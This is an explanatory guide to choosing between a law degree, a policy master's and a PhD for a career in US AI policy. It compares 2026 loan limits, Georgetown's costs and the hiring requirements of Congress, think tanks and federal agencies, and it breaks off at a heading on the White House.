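# Choosing between a JD, an MPP and a PhD for a career in US AI policy

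## What are the three degrees, and what does each cost?

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments should regulate, fund, buy and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, most national policy work happens in Washington, DC. The most common graduate degrees among policy professionals there are the policy master's, such as the Master of Public Policy (MPP), the law degree (Juris Doctor, or JD) and the PhD. The field doesn't generally require any particular one. They take from nine months to six years, and their prices differ by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

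Three kinds of employer matter for the choice of degree. Congress writes laws and sets budgets, and its members and committees hire staff to research, draft and negotiate. Think tanks are research organisations, mostly nonprofits, that publish analysis and proposals for officials. The executive branch (the federal agencies and the White House) turns laws into regulations, enforces them and spends the money. Many people move between the three. Congressional offices care least about formal credentials, so someone who starts there with only a bachelor's degree may find it hard to move elsewhere later.

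Much of the published advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good. Its main guide on the subject, *US policy master's degrees*, draws on the experience of people who have worked in Washington for several years and on conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. Its companion guide, *Should you go to law school in the US*, offers what the organisation calls "best guesses". Both guides are informed opinion, and the tuition figures and loan rules further down are firmer.

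### What each degree teaches and permits

A full-time policy master's usually takes two academic years with a summer internship between them, though a few programmes take as little as nine months. Students spend much of the first year on required courses and the second on electives, often with a capstone, a group project for an outside client. An MPP typically requires economics, statistics and management, and focuses more on domestic policy. Degrees in international affairs or security studies leave more room for international relations, history and military affairs, which would suit someone who wants to work on chip export controls or military uses of AI. Students also learn to write policy memos, which are quite unlike academic essays. Admission is easier than many applicants expect. 80,000 Hours puts acceptance rates at 15% to 50% for the top schools and up to about 80% for less competitive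 ones, and work experience can make up for weak grades. The degree carries no licence, so its value depends on how employers regard it and on what the student does in Washington while earning it.

A JD takes three years full time, and 80,000 Hours advises against it for people who can't spend at least 50 hours a week on schoolwork. First-year students learn to analyse legal questions and study subjects such as federal court procedure, property and the division of power between Congress and the states. Students choose their courses after the first year, and the elective closest to AI policy is probably administrative law, which covers how far an agency can stretch its existing powers to regulate something new and when a court will stop it. Competitive law schools look for high undergraduate grades and a high score on the LSAT or GRE entrance test. JD holders who are admitted to the bar can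 do work that is legally reserved for lawyers, such as giving legal advice, arguing cases in court, and serving as an agency's attorney-adviser or an organisation's general counsel.

The PhD is a research degree that often takes five or six years in the US. Computer science students learn to build and test systems, while political science students learn formal theory and quantitative methods. The degree confers no licence either, but universities generally expect professors outside the law school to have a PhD, and some think tanks value a PhD or a JD more than a master's. PhD students have less room for outside work than policy master's students because their funding tends to come with conditions. Georgetown University's *Ph.D. Fellowships*, for example, go only to full-time students, and fellows may not take another job at the university.

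### Why the school matters more than the title

Universities use the names of policy degrees loosely. Chris Blattman, a policy school professor quoted by 80,000 Hours, could find no systematic difference between an MPA (Master of Public Administration), an MPP and a master's in international affairs. Yale combines the labels in one degree, the Master in Public Policy in Global Affairs. An applicant learns more from a program's required courses and its recent graduates' jobs than from the degree's name.

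The more useful distinction is between academic and practical programmes, and one university can offer both. At Harvard, the Kennedy School trains practitioners, while the Department of Government trains researchers. Academic programmes like the Department of Government's do not usually lead straight into Washington policy jobs.

80,000 Hours recommends studying in Washington, especially at Georgetown or Johns Hopkins SAIS (its School of Advanced International Studies), and also names George Washington University and American University as major policy schools. It makes an exception for Harvard's Kennedy School in Massachusetts, whose reputation is strong enough to make up for the location. The Washington schools hold evening classes and keep workloads low enough for students to intern or even work full-time. Many of the teachers are adjuncts who also have policy jobs. Employers often fill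 posts through people they know, without advertising, and many agencies, think tanks and congressional offices prefer or require interns to be graduate students. A student who works throughout a Washington master's can therefore graduate with a network and two years of relevant experience as well as the degree. However, the advice comes from people who built their own careers in the city, and they may overrate the route they know.

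### The case for each degree, and the trouble with it

80,000 Hours treats the policy master's as the default because it usually gives the best balance of benefit to cost. It takes less time than a JD or a PhD, leaves time for work, and lets a student try several policy areas before choosing one. 80,000 Hours still advises most people to work for one to three years first, since many go straight from college to graduate school with little idea of what they want from it.

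The main objection is that the student may be paying largely for a signal. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, attributing some of the demand for master's degrees to degree inflation, which it thinks is probably bad for society. But it argues that an individual applicant still has to compete with people who hold the degree. That is a fair answer for someone with a scholarship or an employer who pays, but a weaker one for someone who must borrow the full price, and borrowing became much harder in July 2026.

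Advocates of the JD, including Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has worked on AI governance at OpenAI, see it as an asset across government. Some posts require it, and others implicitly favour it. It also teaches people to spot where a policy will fail, for example because a court might intervene, an agency lacks the authority, or officials might read a text differently from its drafters. This skill is close to the core of AI policy work, since most proposals would give an existing agency a new task or have Congress create a new agency.

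However, a JD can lead people into private practice instead of policy. According to 80,000 Hours, the overwhelming majority of law graduates practise law, and a large share of those from top schools work at big firms, on corporate deals or in defence of large companies. It says many of them had planned on something else, though it acknowledges that the evidence for this is anecdotal. The change is plausible, because debt makes a high salary hard to refuse, and classmates who are all applying to the same firms make that choice look normal. Someone who wants a policy career should decide before enrolling how to handle these pressures. Practising law can still overlap with policy work. Nearly 42,000 practising lawyers worked for the federal government in September 2021, before the staff cuts of 2025, and some of them write regulations or help to verify treaties.

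The university usually pays for a PhD, and the student gains real expertise in a field where shallow analysis can do damage. 80,000 Hours worries that untrained amateurs who take on urgent global problems can make them worse, and it thinks a doctorate lowers that risk. Yet it does not generally recommend a PhD in science or engineering as a way into policy. Five or six years is a long time to prepare for work that rarely calls for original research. The degree makes most sense for people who want to do the research anyway, or who want jobs that require a PhD.

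This ranking is fairly new. In the late 2010s, 80,000 Hours ranked graduate study in machine learning at a top-10 school first for AI policy careers, and law at Yale or Harvard second. Its later guides ranked the policy master's first and rated law school only "sometimes recommended". The law guide's content dates from the Biden years, since it lists Ron Klain, who left in February 2023, as White House chief of staff. The master's guide points readers to the Presidential Management Fellowship, a federal entry programme that President Trump ended in February 2025. The emphasis therefore shifted from scarce technical knowledge and elite names towards time and access. Both the early and later advice assumed a loan system that no longer exists.

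### The federal loan rules since July 2026

Until 1 July 2026, graduate students could borrow up to the full cost of attendance from the federal government, largely through the Grad PLUS programme. Congress ended this in a law of 4 July 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and the Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education* (2026) is the final rule implementing it. New borrowers can no longer use Grad PLUS, and how much they can still borrow from the government depends on how it classifies their degree.

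Federal student loan rules class law as a "professional" degree, so a JD student can borrow up to $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Federal Student Loan Program Changes to Take Effect on July 1* (2026). Students in graduate programmes not classed as professional can borrow up to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total. During the rulemaking, some commenters asked the Department of Education to count public policy as professional, but it refused. A separate lifetime cap of $257,500 covers undergraduate and graduate loans together.

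Some details bear directly on this choice:

- Students who were already enrolled on 30 June 2026, and had taken a federal loan for that programme before July, keep the old terms for the expected length of the degree. They lose them if they withdraw or transfer to another university.
- Part-time students can borrow only in proportion to their course load. Someone who studies half time for a policy master's can borrow $10,250 a year, which takes some of the shine off the plan of working while studying.
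- A university may set a lower limit for a particular programme, as long as it applies the limit to every student in it.
- For joint degrees such as a JD/MPP, the Department settled in November 2025 on a threshold of 50% of total credits for treating the student as professional, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Detailed Provisions From Nov. RISE Neg Reg Committee* (2025). A JD normally makes up well over half of such a pairing, but that was a proposal, and applicants should ask the school how it applies the final rule.

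A court ruling has since changed part of this, with little effect on policy students. On 24 June 2026 a federal district court in Washington suspended several of the criteria that the Department had added to the definition of a professional degree. Federal Student Aid then published the Department's interim list, *Update to List of Professional Degree Programs Due to Court Order* (2026). Nursing and physical therapy gained the higher limit. Law already had it, on grounds that the order does not affect. The Department named public policy neither as qualifying nor as failing. Thompson Coburn (2026), another law firm, describes the many degrees in that position as "in purgatory", and Duane Morris's *NAICU Webinar RISE on Hold* (2026) told colleges not to reclassify any of them as professional on their own authority. In practice, the limit for a policy master's student is $20,500.

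That could still change but probably won't. The statutory test is whether a degree prepares people to begin practice in a profession, demands skill beyond a bachelor's degree and generally leads to a licence, and there is no licence for policy analysts. *Financial Aid Litigation*, a tracker from the financial aid administrators' association NASFAA, showed no final ruling in the main cases when it was last updated on 24 November 2026. On 18 December, a court will hear argument in a suit by a coalition of states, and briefing will close in the case behind the June order. None of these suits has lifted the dollar limits themselves.

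### What the degrees cost at one university

Georgetown offers all three degrees in Washington, so its 2026–27 prices are easy to compare. Georgetown University's *2026-27 Graduate Program Cost of Attendance* lists $97,433 for a year of full-time public policy study, including $67,263 in tuition and fees. Georgetown Law's *Tuition & Cost of Attendance* lists $124,600 for a year of the JD, including $87,588 in tuition. For the PhD, Georgetown University says that one department, mathematics and statistics, promises every student full tuition, health insurance and a stipend of $40,922, with funding available through the fifth year. The table multiplies these figures by the length of each degree and assumes that prices stay flat, although they will change. The last row assumes that the student could otherwise have earned $70,000 a year before tax, a round number chosen only for illustration.

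| | MPP, two years | JD, three years | PhD, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuition (for the MPP, with fees and health insurance) | $134,526 | $262,764 | $0 |
| Full budget with living costs | $194,866 | $373,800 | Living costs only |
| Most a new student can borrow federally | $41,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Budget left after federal loans | $153,866 | $223,800 | Little or none |
| Stipend | None | None | $204,610 |
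| Pay given up | $140,000 | $210,000 | $350,000 |

Although law students have a higher federal loan limit, the JD student still has to find $74,600 a year beyond federal loans, nearly as much as the MPP student's $76,933. The JD student has to do this for three years, and ends up owing far more.

In tuition and lost pay, the JD costs about $473,000, the MPP about $275,000 and the PhD about $145,000. The PhD costs the least because the stipend makes up for much of the missing salary. A sixth year without funding would add at least $70,000 and still leave the PhD less expensive than the MPP at list price. Georgetown does not guarantee summer stipends, but its nine-month stipend exceeds the $30,170 that the university budgets for a master's student's living and other indirect costs. The main drawback of a PhD is the time it takes, which matters more if the student thinks the important decisions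 about AI will come soon.

The cheapest way to earn Georgetown's MPP is to keep a job and study in the evening. The evening program takes three years and costs about $129,000 in tuition and fees, and the student gives up no salary. That is less than half the combined cost of the full-time program. These totals are approximate because Georgetown's pages list slightly different rates per credit: $2,601 from the financial aid office, $2,652 for the MPP in the McCourt School's *Admissions & Tuition*, and a general graduate rate of $2,758 from the student accounts office. Over the degree's 48 credits, the lowest and highest rates differ by about $7,500.

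Few policy students pay the list price. At McCourt, Georgetown's policy school, 83% of enrolled students received merit or gift awards in 2025–26, according to the McCourt School's *Tuition & Aid*. An applicant's cost therefore depends mainly on the size of the award. An award of half the tuition would take about $62,000 off the full-time MPP, but with living costs included, the student would still be more than $90,000 short after federal loans. Students could try to fill that gap with private loans, but Krupnick (2026), in *Nowhere to turn*, found that many private lenders are wary of students in fields that may not pay well. Krupnick was writing mainly about health care, but policy salaries seem likely to worry the same lenders. Law students with corporate prospects should have less trouble borrowing.

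Law school can also be much cheaper. The University of the District of Columbia's law school charges full-time students between $12,438 and $24,873 a year in tuition, depending on where they live, which is well below the federal loan limit. Its degree is less prestigious, which matters somewhat to employers who care about degrees at all.

Help with loan repayment can lower the cost of a degree for graduates who go into public service. Many law schools run loan repayment assistance programmes, which pay part of the debt of graduates in lower-paid public-interest jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks this support makes law school workable for people without family money, though the terms vary and are worth reading before accepting a place. The federal Public Service Loan Forgiveness scheme cancels the remaining balance for borrowers who make ten years of qualifying payments while working for a government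 or an eligible nonprofit.

Loan forgiveness is worth far more to a lawyer than to someone with a policy master's. Under the new income-based Repayment Assistance Plan, a borrower who earns more than $100,000 pays 10% of income. A graduate with no dependents and a steady income of $105,000 would therefore pay $875 a month. If she owes $150,000 from a JD, she will have paid $105,000 after ten years, and the government will cancel at least $45,000, or more once interest is counted. With $41,000 in debt from an MPP, she would repay the loan in about five years, leaving nothing to forgive. Forgiveness does not cover private loans, so it does not help with the largest part of an MPP student's gap.

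New borrowers who choose no repayment plan are put in the Tiered Standard plan, and Faegre Drinker notes that payments under it do not count towards forgiveness. Some advocacy groups worried about a rule that would have let the Department exclude employers with a "substantial illegal purpose". A court struck it down on 30 June 2026, and by 21 October the Department had dropped its appeal, according to NASFAA. Borrowers sued on 30 October over delayed decisions and missing payment credits, and the court has not yet ruled.

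## What do congressional offices and think tanks look for?

Congressional offices and think tanks both hire people straight from college. A congressional staffer can rise to run a member's office without a graduate degree, but most senior research posts at think tanks go to people with a master's, a JD or a PhD. Long experience sometimes counts instead.

### Congress: where a bachelor's degree can lead

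Each member of Congress hires a personal staff and decides whom to promote. A new graduate often starts as a staff assistant, who greets visitors and handles requests for information. The next step is legislative correspondent, who mostly answers constituents' letters about policy. A legislative assistant follows bills on a set of issues and advises the member on them, and a legislative director manages the policy staff.

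Congressional jobs suit generalists. A legislative assistant might cover AI alongside health care and transport, and may have only a few hours to brief the member before a vote. Deep training in one field doesn't help much with that. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* recommends congressional work for people who thrive in a fast, social and political setting and can work long hours. Staff almost always pick a party and stay with it, so an applicant's politics can matter as much as a degree.

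The fullest data come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *2019 House of Representatives Compensation and Diversity Study Report*, for which the consulting firm ICF surveyed all 10,356 House staff and got 5,290 replies. Chiefs of staff, who run members' offices, typically had a bachelor's degree and earned an average of $135,703 a year. Legislative directors also typically had a bachelor's. In the study, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 53.3% of staff across the House and a master's for 19.8%.

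The same survey gives a rough idea of how fast staff advance. Legislative assistants in committee and leadership offices had worked in the House for an average of 3.3 years and in their current post for 0.9, so they took about two and a half years to reach it. Legislative directors in members' offices took a little over four and a half. A strong junior staffer can therefore expect to reach a policy job in two to three years. But the figure for legislative assistants is based on only 25 people, and both figures exclude anyone who quit before being promoted. Posts open up often, since staff in members' offices had been in their current jobs for an average of only 2.5 years.

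### Why committees ask for more

A committee covers a defined field, and its staff prepare hearings, draft bills and question agencies about how they carry out the law. Expertise is valuable in this work, and committees can pay for it. House committee staff earned $102,400 on average in 2019, compared with $56,340 for staff in members' offices.

Committee staff also tend to have more formal education than personal office staff. Casey Burgat, then a fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, analysed records from March 2019 compiled by LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff. R Street's *Working On The Hill* reports that nearly 60% of personal office staff had stopped at a bachelor's degree, compared with a little over a third of committee staff. About 29% of committee staff had a master's, against less than 18% in personal offices, and committees employed far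 more lawyers. In *Congressional diversity and pay*, also from R Street, Burgat warned that neither these records nor the House survey fully represent House staff. For instance, some offices may have required their staff to answer the survey while others discouraged it.

Even so, committee staff don't always need a graduate degree. The House survey reached 187 committee and leadership aides with the title "professional staff", who do much of the policy work. They typically had a bachelor's degree, but they also averaged 8.2 years in the federal government, including 5.6 in the House.

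The usual figures for the House and Senate together come from a 2017 survey, cited by 80,000 Hours, in which about 16% of congressional staff in Washington had a JD and about 30% had a master's. This is very probably the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group's *Congressional Capacity Survey*, in which political scientists sent questionnaires to 8,485 staff and received 441 replies. The reported margin of error of 4.5 percentage points covers only chance variation. Only about 5% of staff replied, so the true shares could be further off if people with graduate degrees were more willing to take part in academic research.

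The two percentages shouldn't be added together, because some people have both degrees. The House's lower figure for master's degrees doesn't contradict them, because the House survey also covered caseworkers in members' home districts and counted only each person's highest degree. All these numbers predate the recent rush of AI bills, and committees may now put more weight on technical knowledge.

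### Where a JD counts most in Congress

A JD is most clearly useful for the post of counsel, which exists in both members' offices and committees. Counsels draft legislation, prepare hearings and write legal memos. In the House survey, the typical counsel in a member's office had a law degree. Each chamber also has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bill text. Non-lawyers draft bills too, but a lawyer is better able to notice, for example, that a definition of "AI developer" would cover a university lab.

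The judiciary committees are the most natural place for a lawyer interested in AI to work, because they deal with copyright, antitrust and the courts. Working there as counsel can also lead to much more senior jobs. Ron Klain, for example, was chief counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee long before he became White House chief of staff.

In a member's office, however, a law degree may not pay off quickly. In 2019, counsels there earned $69,031 on average, while legislative directors earned $84,929. The counsels had spent 2.6 years in the House, or 5.6 years counting three years of law school, and the legislative directors had spent 6.7 years in the House. So someone who skipped law school and kept getting promoted could earn about $16,000 more after roughly one more year, without law school debt. The comparison is loose because legislative directors manage people and only 51 counsels answered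 the survey.

The House helps some staff repay their student loans. In 2019, 27.7% of counsels in its committee and leadership offices received this help, which averaged $794 a month.

### What the $15,000 pay gap can and cannot show

80,000 Hours reports that congressional staff with a master's degree earn about $15,000 a year more on average than those with only a bachelor's, but this difference does not measure the value of the degree.

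Part of the pay gap arises because staff with a master's are more likely to work on committees. Even if a master's made no difference to pay within members' offices or within committees, staff with a master's would earn on average over $6,000 more than those with a bachelor's. This estimate uses Burgat's shares and the 2019 average salaries, and assumes for illustration that members' offices employ five people for every one on a committee.

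The gap is smaller within one kind of office. *When it comes to staff pay, attorneys now rule the House* (Hetrick, 2020) uses LegiStorm's records to compare pay in House personal offices. Staff with a bachelor's earned about $54,000 on average and those with a master's $62,000, a difference of $8,000. PhD holders earned $72,000 and JD holders $81,000. In the Senate, PhD holders earned the most, because larger budgets let members hire more specialists.

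Even the $8,000 probably overstates what a master's adds. People with graduate degrees tend to be older and may have more experience. 80,000 Hours also warns that ability, money and parental support help people both to get degrees and to succeed in policy. And many staff earn the degree while they work, according to Roll Call's *One Foot in Congress, the Other in Grad School* (2018), which gives the example of Claire Viall, a senior legislative assistant who took a part-time master's in public policy at George Washington University. If someone like her later earns more, it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from the degree and how much from the years on the job.

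House pay rose by an average of 5.8% for each year in a job, so a staffer on $54,000 who stayed for two more years, instead of leaving for a full-time master's, could expect their salary to rise by about $6,400. A promotion can raise pay by more. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* puts median pay at $66,866 for a legislative correspondent, $78,605 for a legislative assistant and $120,715 for a legislative director. Pay alone is therefore a weak reason for someone who already has a job in Congress to leave for a full-time master's. Better reasons are moving to a committee or working outside Congress later.

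### Think tanks: how requirements rise with seniority

Think tanks hire for research and writing, and they care more about degrees than congressional offices do. Research assistants, who gather material and check facts for senior colleagues, often have only a bachelor's degree. Analysts do more of the research and writing themselves, research fellows lead projects, and senior fellows are expected to be authorities in their field.

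According to 80,000 Hours, more senior posts usually require at least a master's and often a PhD. It also quotes a guide to think tank careers that describes a master's plus several years of policy or government experience as roughly equivalent to a PhD in many hiring decisions. The main exceptions are some older think tanks, which may require a PhD.

The type of think tank matters as well as the level of the job. In *Devaluing the Think Tank* (2012), Tevi Troy, a former deputy secretary of health and human services, describes the early think tanks as "universities without students", where scholars studied policy questions and mostly kept out of political fights. In 1971, for example, the American Enterprise Institute sent Congress a study of a proposed supersonic aircraft a few days after the Senate had voted on it, and its president explained that the institute hadn't wanted to affect the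 vote. This so baffled two congressional aides that they set out to create the Heritage Foundation, which opened in 1973 to promote conservative policies openly. The Center for American Progress followed on the left in 2003, and by 2008 was spending about 40% of its resources on communication and outreach.

Troy and a researcher at the Hudson Institute looked up the education of think tank scholars. At a group of think tanks founded before 1960, 53% of scholars had a PhD. The share was 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980, and 13% at those founded later. 80,000 Hours takes these figures from Daniel Drezner's book *The Ideas Industry* (2017), which reports Troy's count.

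The pattern makes sense, because an organisation that wants to win a vote next month needs people who can write quickly and know the staff on the relevant committee. The exact percentages deserve less trust, because Troy did not list the think tanks in each group and the data are about 15 years old. He was also arguing that the newer think tanks had become less valuable, although he accepted that people can do good policy work without a PhD.

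### Is a JD a good degree for think tank work?

Advisers disagree about which degree is best for think tank work. Some Washington practitioners advise people set on think tank research against starting a law degree, because it's less useful there than in government, and generally favour a master's. But 80,000 Hours says a JD or PhD can be an advantage over a master's at some think tanks.

Job adverts are one way to test both views. Two of the larger employers in AI policy research are RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). RAND's recent adverts include *AI Evaluations Research Associate*, *AI Policy Resident* (2026), *Research Lead AI Security Policy* and the more technical *Research Lead AI Cyber Testing Evaluation*. CSET has advertised for a mid-level analyst, general research fellows (*Research Fellow Applications*) and a specialist (*Frontier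 AI Research Lead*). The table lists the jobs roughly from junior to senior.

| Employer | Post | Date | Degree and experience required |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Research associate, AI evaluations | 2025 | Bachelor's; a master's, JD or PhD preferred |
| RAND | AI policy resident | June 2026 | At least a bachelor's, in one of many fields, including law |
| CSET | Mid-level analyst | July 2025 | Bachelor's and 5 years, or master's and 2 years |
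| CSET | Research fellow | Undated | Master's, JD or PhD, or else 5 years' experience |
| CSET | Research fellow, frontier AI | October 2025 | Master's, JD or PhD, and 3 years |
| RAND | Research lead, AI security policy | 2025 | PhD or JD and 3 years, or master's and 6 years |
| RAND | Research lead, AI cyber testing | Early 2026 | PhD and 3 years, master's and 6 years, or bachelor's and 8 years |

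RAND's advert for the AI security policy lead supports 80,000 Hours' view. The job requires three years of experience with a JD or a PhD, and six with a master's. A lawyer could therefore qualify six years after college, with three years of law school and three of work, while someone with a two-year master's or a five-year PhD would need eight.

At CSET, a JD has no such advantage. The frontier AI post requires three years of experience whichever graduate degree the applicant has, so a master's is the fastest route at five years including the degree, compared with six for a JD and eight for a PhD. RAND's cyber testing post lists degrees mostly in computing, engineering, mathematics and policy, and does not list the JD.

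The warning against law school is too strong, at least for policy research at CSET and RAND, which both accept a JD for senior work. But it's sound advice for someone who has no other use for a law degree. A master's is shorter and usually cheaper, and CSET gives it the same weight as a JD. RAND gives a JD extra credit, but saving two years in reaching one kind of job hardly justifies a third year of tuition by itself. The experience also has to be relevant, and three years of corporate deals at a law firm may not count.

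The case for a JD is much stronger at organisations that do legal research. 80,000 Hours suggests the Center for Democracy and Technology and Public Knowledge for law graduates who want to combine research with policymaking. It also mentions the Institute for Law and AI, where lawyers have explored how civil lawsuits could reduce catastrophic biological risks, a question that is hard to answer without legal training.

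These adverts also include exceptions to Troy's pattern. RAND, one of the oldest think tanks, will consider someone with a bachelor's degree and eight years of experience to lead research on AI and cyber security, while CSET, one of the newest, requires a graduate degree for its frontier AI post. Applicants will learn more from the job advert than from the age of the institution. However, someone who just meets the minimum requirements may be competing with people who have both a PhD and government experience.

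### What think tanks want besides a degree

A PhD may get an applicant an interview without getting them the job. In the R Street Institute's *Preparing for unforeseen opportunities outside academia*, a political scientist describes finishing a doctorate at New York University and getting no interviews for university posts. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, offered an interview, but for a job in public administration, a subject the applicant had barely written about. The applicant impressed one of the interviewers by mentioning a book about gin they had recently read in order to review it, as proof that they could write about anything at short notice.

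The author spent 11 years there before moving to a think tank, and says that both employers prized the degree. The author adds that neither would have hired someone who hadn't also applied political science to practical problems, mastered unfamiliar subjects and written for general readers. This is one person's account, but it fits the way think tanks recruit. In its *Research Analysts* advert, which has a July 2026 deadline, CSET asks for a writing sample along with the CV and cover letter. An applicant can produce one during any of the three degrees, or without a degree, by publishing a short analysis of a current bill or regulation.

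Pay varies widely between think tanks. CSET's research analysts can expect $72,000 to $80,000 a year, about the same as a legislative assistant in the House. RAND's AI policy residents, who work on fixed-term contracts, can earn between $110,900 and $183,300, according to an April 2026 job advert.

Students can also work at a think tank before they graduate. In mid-2026, CSET was looking for a Georgetown master's student to help classify more than 14,000 pieces of space debris. The subject has little to do with AI, but the student would gain research experience and work alongside people who hire AI policy researchers.

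## What do federal agencies and the White House look for?

Most federal agencies follow published rules that match degrees to ranks and allow relevant work to count instead. White House offices are much smaller, and most of their staff arrive with years of experience and good connections. Both have become harder to get into. Agencies lost more than a tenth of their staff between December 2024 and January 2026, and a well-known entry programme for people with graduate degrees has closed.

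### How a degree becomes a rank

Most agencies place staff on the General Schedule (GS), which runs from GS-1 to GS-15 and sets rank and pay. 80,000 Hours sums up the entry rules as GS-5 for a bachelor's degree, GS-9 for a master's or JD, and GS-11 for a PhD, or equivalent work experience.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) writes the rules for federal hiring. OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Standards* match this summary for administrative posts, a group that covers program analysts and many other general policy staff. Some further details matter to someone choosing a degree:

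- A JD counts for GS-9 only if it relates to the work. It earns no higher grade than a master's in these posts.
- One year of graduate study, or a strong undergraduate record, is enough for GS-7.
- From GS-7 upwards, a year of relevant work at the level of the grade below can replace the degree. Someone with a bachelor's and a year of GS-9-level work qualifies for GS-11, just as a new PhD does.
- From GS-12 upwards only experience counts, except in research posts, where a master's is enough for GS-11 and a PhD for GS-12.

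People can also combine study and work. Someone halfway through the second year of a master's, with six months of experience at GS-7 level, qualifies for GS-9 by meeting half of the education requirement and half of the experience requirement. The first year of study doesn't count towards this total because it only earns GS-7. A part-time student with a relevant job could therefore move up a grade before finishing the degree.

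Attorney posts differ from general policy posts because OPM sets no government-wide standard for them, so each agency decides what to ask for. OPM's *Guide For Federal Attorney Recruiting and Hiring* (2026) lists a JD, active bar membership and experience in the agency's field as possible requirements. According to OPM's *Guidance on Schedule A Authority for Attorney Hiring* (2026), entry-level attorneys typically start at GS-11, and agencies may hire people with no legal experience. A JD therefore leads to a higher starting grade in an attorney post than in a general policy post.

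Meeting the standards only gets an applicant past the first screen. OPM's *General Schedule Qualification Policies* (2022) explains that the standards aren't meant to rank candidates or identify the best ones. Agencies can add their own essential requirements, and for specialised work they can reject applicants who have studied a subject but never worked in it, so a new MPP graduate who qualifies for GS-9 on paper may still have no chance of getting the job.

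### What each degree is worth in starting pay

The table uses the lowest pay step for each grade in OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, which covers the Washington area. It assumes that a master's takes two years, a JD three and a PhD five. The rows for experienced staff assume that someone joins at GS-5 with a bachelor's and is promoted after one year in each grade, the earliest the rules allow.

| Applicant | Years since college | Grade | Pay in 2026 |
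|---|---|---|---|
| New bachelor's graduate | 0 | GS-5 | $46,610 |
| New master's graduate | 2 | GS-9 | $70,623 |
| Bachelor's and two years in an agency | 2 | GS-9 | $70,623 |
| New JD, policy post | 3 | GS-9 | $70,623 |
| New JD, attorney post | 3 | Typically GS-11 | $85,447 |
| Bachelor's and three years in an agency | 3 | GS-11 | $85,447 |
| New PhD, policy post | 5 | GS-11 | $85,447 |
| New PhD, research post | 5 | GS-12 | $102,415 |
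| Bachelor's and five years in an agency | 5 | GS-13 | $121,785 |

Under these assumptions, a master's gives no advantage in rank over going straight to work. The bachelor's holder reaches GS-9 just as a classmate finishes the master's, and has earned about $104,000 at 2026 rates by then. After five years, the bachelor's holder outranks the new PhD. Someone with a strong undergraduate record could start at GS-7 and reach GS-9 a year sooner.

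That is the best case, though. The rules set when a person becomes eligible for promotion, but the agency must still have a higher-graded job and choose that person for it. Few people will move up every year. The bachelor's holder also has to find a GS-5 job that leads towards policy work.

The experience can come from outside an agency. Someone who has spent four years in a congressional office or at a think tank could qualify for GS-12 if a year of that work was relevant and equivalent to GS-11. The hiring agency decides whether it was, so the application needs to describe the work in enough detail to show its level.

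A master's degree helps most when someone has no relevant experience. A teacher who wants to move into technology policy might have to start at GS-5, but with a relevant master's could start at GS-9 and earn $24,013 more a year.

### Do degrees get people promoted?

Graduate degrees are much more common at the top of the scale. 80,000 Hours worked out the shares from FedScope, a federal workforce database:

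| Grade | Undergraduate degree only | Master's or equivalent | PhD or equivalent | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-9 | 30.2% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| GS-12 | 35.8% | 22.6% | 3.7% | 37.9% |
| GS-15 | 42.5% | 31.7% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

The guide doesn't date these figures, but like its other advice, they probably predate the 2025 cuts. FedScope is now defunct, and OPM launched a replacement in January 2026, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026). On the new site, OPM reports that 46.1% of federal employees have less than a four-year degree. As of March 2026, 45.6% of General Schedule staff were in grades 9 to 12, according to OPM's *Compensation, Performance & Leave*. Neither figure shows how education varies by grade, so the older table is still more useful.

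The table doesn't show the effect of a degree on promotion. Different grades involve different kinds of work. A GS-9 might process insurance claims, while a GS-15 might run a laboratory. Many employees earn a master's after they join, often at the agency's expense, so the promotion may come before the degree. As with congressional pay, people who get degrees may also have other advantages. Apart from research posts, OPM's standards give no credit for a degree above GS-11.

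The share of people with only an undergraduate degree also rises with grade, and they are the largest group at GS-15. So graduate degrees are common among senior federal staff, but many don't have one. The table is of little use for judging law degrees, because it is unclear whether the "equivalent" degrees include JDs.

### Which degree suits which AI job?

A JD is the natural choice for attorney posts, some of which involve a lot of policy work. In 2026, USAJOBS's *Attorney-Advisor (General)* advertised a GS-14 post in the office of OPM's inspector general. The lawyer would give policy guidance, advise on legislation and regulation, and represent the office in legal disputes. In AI policy, a lawyer might work for the Federal Trade Commission, which has investigated companies for deceptive claims about "AI-powered" products.

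Lawyers are also useful at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced AI chips and has to specify which items it restricts and where they can go. The bureau also needs people who understand chips, trade or China, many of whom will have no legal training.

Agencies don't have to advertise attorney jobs publicly. OPM encourages them to recruit through law schools, professional associations and alumni networks, so a student choosing a law school has good reason to ask which agencies recruit there.

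A PhD is most useful for scientific work. 80,000 Hours lists senior science policy and research-funding jobs among the posts that require one. PhD holders could also work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests what advanced AI systems can do and develops ways to measure their safety and reliability.

For technical posts, however, the subject of a degree can matter more than its level. OPM puts computer science, data science, engineering and economics in a separate professional group, where applicants generally need a degree or substantial coursework in the field before any graduate study counts. A computer science graduate with a few years of relevant work may qualify for a job that is closed to someone with an MPP or a political science PhD who lacks the required computer science courses.

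A policy master's is the best fit for general policy jobs, though it is rarely the only way to get one. Many of these jobs are classified as miscellaneous administration and program work, which has no degree requirement, according to *Data Analyst 0301*, a page from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Foreign affairs and international relations jobs generally require study in the field. The Office of Personnel Management usually accepts a major from either a bachelor's or a higher degree, so an engineer could meet that requirement with a master's in international affairs.

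### The White House: credentials and connections

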